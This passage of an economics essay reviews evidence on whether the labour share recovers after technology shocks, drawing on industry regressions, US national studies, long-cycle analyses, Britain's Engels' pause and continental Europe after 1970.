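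Even a lasting preference for work done by people would protect the labour share only if that work were a bottleneck. If concerts by human musicians are supplementary, spending on them shrinks relative to a growing economy. But if only people can provide some necessary kind of care, and the elasticity of substitution (σ) between that care and everything else is below one, the price of care rises as computers make other things abundant. In the constant-elasticity formula, unlimited growth in computing power would then push the labour share towards 100 percent.

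## Evidence on how long past falls lasted

No data set both isolates a single technology shock and tracks the labour share long enough to show whether it recovers. Industry data isolate shocks best but cover only the first few years after them. National and historical records cover decades, but they combine the effects of technology with those of wars, trade, wage bargaining and everything else that moves the share.

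### Industries in the years after a shock

Autor and Salomons traced what happens to an industry, year by year, after its total factor productivity (TFP) rises. They used local projections, which are separate regressions for each number of years, k, after the shock:

ln(outcome in year t + k) − ln(outcome in year t − 1) = b(k) × Δ ln TFP\* + controls + error

Here Δ ln TFP\* is TFP growth in the same industry in other countries over the year ending in t − 1. The estimates b(0), b(1), b(2) and so on give the path of the outcome. Each comes from its own regression, so the path can take any shape, including a fall followed by a recovery. The controls include TFP growth in the years after the shock, which helps separate the effect of one shock from those of later ones.

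The labour share hardly moves at first, then falls and levels off after about three years. Hours and the wage bill follow a similar path. None of them recovers within the roughly five years the estimates cover.

This period is too short to rule out a slow recovery. If the labour share were down 0.57 log points after three years (the main estimate) and half of the loss faded every ten years, the share would still be down 0.50 log points two years later. The 95 percent range for the main estimate runs from −0.86 to −0.28, which is too wide to distinguish this recovery from a permanent fall.

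Their estimate for five-year changes, −0.35 log points, covers a slightly longer horizon because it relates each change in the share to TFP growth in the previous five years. The share was still falling on average. But TFP growth late in one five-year period has most of its effect in the next, which could hide a rebound from earlier shocks.

A longer series would not fully solve the problem, because comparing industries misses any recovery that comes from pay rising across the whole economy.

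### A national dip that turns into a rise

In *Redistributive shocks and productivity shocks*, Ríos-Rull and Santaeulalia-Llopis (2010) estimate a very different path using American national data. After an unexpected rise in national productivity, the labour share typically falls at once, then climbs above its average and stays there for years, a pattern economists call overshooting.

The Minneapolis Fed's *The Labor of a Renaissance Man* (2008) gives the size and timing from an earlier version of the paper. The table shows them beside the industry results.

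| Time after the shock | Labour share of the industry, relative to other industries | Labour share of the United States |
|---|---|---|
| At once | Little change | Just over 0.2% below average |
| 18 months | Falling | Back to average |
| 3 years | Levels off below its starting point | Above average |
| 5 years | Still below its starting point | Peaks at 0.27% above average |

Chang and Kuo (2022), in *Labor Share Dynamics and Factor Complementarity*, read slightly different figures from the published paper, with the share passing its starting level after about five quarters and peaking about 0.2 percent above it after about 18. Either way, these movements are small compared with a fall of several percentage points since 2000.

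Chang and Kuo explain the overshoot by firms adjusting labour faster than capital. When productivity rises, firms increase hours quickly but need time to add machines, so capital per hour falls. If σ, the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour, is below one, this lowers the labour share. Capital then catches up and the share rises. Wages that adjust slowly make the overshoot larger, because firms hire more while labour is still cheap. Their model produces a peak of 0.17 percent, close to the data.

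Other models reproduce the overshoot through different mechanisms. In *Labour Share and Productivity Dynamics* (Choi and Ríos-Rull, 2021), new technology mostly benefits recently built plants, whose design firms can't change later. In *Persistence of labor share fluctuations and overshooting*, firms can substitute between capital and labour more easily in the long run than in the short run. Since several mechanisms can produce the overshoot, it does not show which of them is at work.

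Ríos-Rull and Santaeulalia-Llopis's 2006 draft assumes, rather than shows, that technology's effect on the labour share is temporary. It covers 1954 to 2004, when their measure of the labour share moved between 66 and just over 71 percent with no visible trend. They treat these movements as departures from a fixed average, and in a model of that kind every effect eventually fades.

The shock that raises productivity and lowers the labour share may be a rise in demand rather than new technology. When customers start buying more, firms first get more output from their existing staff and hire later. Measured productivity therefore jumps and the labour share falls, then the share rises as employment catches up. The labour share's later overshoot fits this sequence well, since the Minneapolis Fed reports that it comes mainly from employment and much less from wages or hours per worker. Cauvel,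 in *The Neo-Goodwinian Model Reconsidered*, found that estimates of how demand and the American wage share affect each other change dramatically after correcting for the effect of demand on productivity.

### Hours after technology shocks

Economists who study employment have tried harder to separate technology from demand. In 1999, Jordi Galí assumed that only technology can change output per hour in the long run, and used this to identify technology shocks in national data. He found that hours worked in the United States fell after technology improved. Lawrence Christiano, Martin Eichenbaum and Robert Vigfusson made the same assumption and found that hours rose. Their model differed from Galí's mainly in using the level of hours rather than the growth of hours.

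Susanto Basu, John Fernald and Miles Kimball avoided this dispute in 2006 by removing from TFP the effects of how intensively firms use their machines and staff, then adding up the industries. When this corrected measure of technology improved, hours and business investment fell sharply and output changed little. After several years, hours and investment had returned to normal and output had risen strongly.

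The labour share may not recover even if hours do. Suppose hours fall 1 percent while output and hourly pay stay the same, so the labour share also falls 1 percent. Later, hours return to normal and output is 2 percent higher than before the shock. The labour share is back to its old level only if hourly pay has also risen 2 percent.

These results help explain why industry and national studies can disagree. Autor and Salomons used TFP growth in other countries, which excludes purely national booms, whereas raw national productivity includes them. The two kinds of study also measure different outcomes. An industry that automates can have a permanently lower labour share than other industries while the national share recovers, for instance if displaced workers find jobs in industries that pay more of their value added to workers. A technology that lowers the labour share equally in every industry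 would reduce the national share without creating a gap between industries.

### Swings that last decades

Most of the movement in the labour share takes far longer than an ordinary recession and recovery. Growiec, McAdam and Mućk (2018), in *Endogenous labor share cycles*, split the variation in the US labour share from 1929 to 2015 into cycles of different lengths. They divided self-employment and other mixed income between labour and capital in the same proportion as other income. They found that cycles longer than eight years account for about 80 percent of the variation, though the figure ranges from 71 to 92 percent depending on the data and how they removed the trend.

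Over short waves, the labour share tends to rise in recessions, but over the longer waves it rises and falls with output.

Growiec and colleagues explain the long waves with an extended version of Acemoglu's model, in which researchers choose whether to make labour or capital more effective. Research takes time to produce results, so the labour share can swing past its long-run level and back. The swings gradually die out under their main settings, but can continue for ever if households are more patient. In both cases the recent decline eventually reverses.

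The evidence for a regular cycle is weaker than the evidence for long swings. Growiec and colleagues report a cycle of about 30 years, but 87 years of data contain fewer than three such cycles. Their method also tests only lengths that fit a whole number of times into the sample, such as 87, 43.5, 29 and 21.75 years. In the quarterly data, which start in 1947, waves of 34.5, 23 and 17.25 years are all statistically significant, so the results don't favour 30 years over other lengths.

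Using longer records, Charpe, Bridji and McAdam (2020), in *Labor Share and Growth in the Long Run*, also found slow swings in the labour share, with cycles of 30 to 50 years in the United States, Britain and France since the nineteenth century. But we can't infer from these cycles alone why the share turned or when it will turn again. Skott and Aboobaker (2025), in *Cyclical patterns of employment, wage inequality and the functional distribution of income*, warn against extrapolating from cyclical patterns to long-term trends.

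### Britain's Industrial Revolution

The best-known case of a labour share that fell and recovered is Britain between about 1800 and 1900. *Engels' pause* (Allen, 2009) named the period of stagnant wages after Friedrich Engels, who described the poverty of English workers in 1845. Between 1780 and 1840, output per worker rose 46 percent and real wages rose 12 percent. Between 1840 and 1900, output per worker rose 90 percent and real wages rose 123 percent.

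The table gives Allen's growth rates in percent a year. The last column is wage growth minus growth in output per worker, which is roughly how fast the labour share changed.

| Period | TFP | Output per worker | Real wage | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1760–1800 | 0.19 | 0.26 | 0.39 | +0.13 |
| 1800–30 | 0.69 | 0.63 | 0.00 | −0.63 |
| 1830–60 | 0.94 | 1.12 | 0.86 | −0.26 |
| 1860–1900 | 0.89 | 1.03 | 1.61 | +0.58 |

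Allen measured the labour share as the earnings of all workers, including the self-employed, divided by GDP. The share fell from about 60 percent in the late eighteenth century to about 50 percent by the mid-nineteenth century, and was back near 60 percent around 1900.

In Allen's account, the fall ended because investment rose enough to meet the demand for capital. Steam power, mechanical spinning and the growth of cities required a great deal of capital, and firms could hardly substitute labour for it (he puts σ at about 0.2). Capital became scarce and the profit rate doubled. Capitalists saved about a fifth of their profits, while workers saved almost nothing, so the shift of income towards profit raised investment from about 6 percent of GDP in 1760 to 11 percent in the 1830s. By the middle of the century, capital was growing as fast as the effective supply of labour, and wages began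 to rise with productivity.

This is close to a transitory effect as defined here, because technical progress did not slow when the labour share stopped falling. Lawrence proposes the same mechanism for the modern United States, but British investment responded strongly to high profits, whereas capital in American manufacturing grew more slowly after 1980 than before.

Food prices and emigration are rival explanations. The Napoleonic Wars and the Corn Laws, which restricted grain imports until 1846, kept food expensive and real wages low. From the 1870s, cheap American grain and emigration raised real wages. Allen's model leaves all of this out and still reproduces the turn around 1840. He fitted the model to the division of income in 1770 and 1860, which guaranteed a match in those two years but not in the timing of changes between them. The model fits less well after 1860. It also leaves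 out unions, factory laws and voting reform, so it cannot show that they were unimportant.

Rapid population growth also helped lower the labour share. When Allen removed it from the model, wages rose almost in step with output and the division of income stayed nearly constant. With fewer new workers to equip, the economy could meet the extra demand for capital without a large shift of income to owners of capital. But population growth alone was not enough to lower the labour share, since the population grew just as fast after 1860, when wages kept up with output.

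Capital's share of income rose from about 20 percent to over 40 percent by the middle of the nineteenth century and stayed near that level until the First World War. Workers therefore regained their share at least partly at the expense of landowners, whose rents shrank relative to national income. Farm rent is too small a part of income today for workers to regain their share in the same way.

The data are also in dispute. Gregory Clark estimates faster wage growth and slower output growth than Allen does, so that workers gained more than owners. Allen replies that Clark's wage series also contains a pause, though a milder one, and that Clark's case depends on doubtful estimates of early output. In the British series that Growiec and colleagues take from Piketty for their online appendix, the labour share declines gradually from 1855 to 1916, a period when Allen has it mostly rising. The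 lag of wages behind output before 1840 is therefore better established than the full recovery of the labour share by 1900.

### Continental Europe after 1970

In continental Europe, a rise in the labour share was followed by a larger fall. Blanchard (1997) divided all business income between labour and capital, so labour's share is what remains after capital's. On average, labour's share rose from 66 percent in 1970 to 69 percent in 1981, then fell to 59 percent in 1995. The shares in the United States, Canada and Britain were fairly stable over the same period.

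Productivity growth slowed in the 1970s, and Blanchard (1998) argues in *Revisiting European Unemployment* that pay growth did not slow with it, which began the rise in the labour share. Profits fell, so firms invested less and gradually moved away from labour. Unemployment rose and profits recovered. This part of the episode resembles the theory of slow investment that Caballero and Hammour applied to France. The later fall in the labour share did not require repealing the institutions behind the wage claims.

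But the share ended 7 points below its 1970 level, and Blanchard concludes that something else reduced firms' demand for labour from the mid-1980s. He suggests that firms may have shed workers they had kept on without needing them, which would move income from workers to owners, or that they may have adopted technologies biased towards capital. National totals are consistent with both explanations. Bergholt and colleagues' later estimates favour labour market factors, but not when they leave out Spain.

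Most of the fall in Europe's labour share after 1981 has lasted, whatever caused it. In Bergholt and colleagues' data, the four largest continental economies had regained less than a tenth of the loss by 2022. Europe has therefore had both a quick reversal and a lasting fall, and the reversal followed a shock to wages rather than to technology.

### Tests for a return to average

A simple equation can test whether the labour share tends to return to a fixed level:

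share this year = constant + ρ × share last year + error

Part of any gap between the share and its average closes every year if ρ is below one, but the gap has no tendency to close if ρ equals one. Growiec and colleagues estimate ρ at 0.92 for annual American data from 1929 to 2015, which would close half of a gap in about nine years. However, the estimate is not quite precise enough to rule out a value of one at the usual 5 percent level.

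Adding a straight-line trend lowers ρ to 0.80 and makes it clearly different from one. But the share then returns to the trend line, which may itself be falling, so this is not evidence of recovery.

The formal tests lean towards the labour share not returning to a fixed level. Every test with no return as its null hypothesis fails to reject it at the 5 percent level, in both the annual and the quarterly data, and the one test with a return as its null hypothesis rejects it in both. But such tests often fail to detect a slow return in a sample of 87 years, so they don't establish that falls are permanent. Growiec and colleagues call the tests inconclusive and believe that the share does return, but very slowly.

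Even a clear result would not identify the cause, because the tests do not distinguish between movements in the labour share that came from a recession, a strike wave or a new machine. If the effects of wage shocks faded and those of automation did not, a single ρ would not describe the persistence of either.

### The American record since 2000

The US labour share has gone a quarter of a century without a recovery, and it reached a record low in 2026. This counts against the more optimistic readings of the evidence. The falling half of a 30-year cycle should last about 15 years, and Growiec and colleagues thought the share was starting to recover at the end of their data in 2015.

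By a rough calculation using the estimate of 0.92 for ρ, if a single shock had left the labour share 5 percentage points below its average in 2011, the gap would have shrunk to about 1.5 points by 2026. The actual share fell further, so either its long-run level has dropped or new shocks have kept pushing it down. To hold the share 5 points below average, new shocks would have to lower it by almost 0.4 points a year.

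Shocks of that size are plausible. Acemoglu and Restrepo estimate the net loss of tasks to machines at 0.35 percent a year between 1987 and 2017. On a labour share of 60 percent, that is about 0.2 percentage points a year, or roughly half of what would be needed. Rising markups, offshoring or faster automation since then could account for the rest. Twenty-five years of low readings are therefore strong evidence that the labour share does not recover quickly on its own, but repeated temporary shocks could explain them about as well as a permanent fall.
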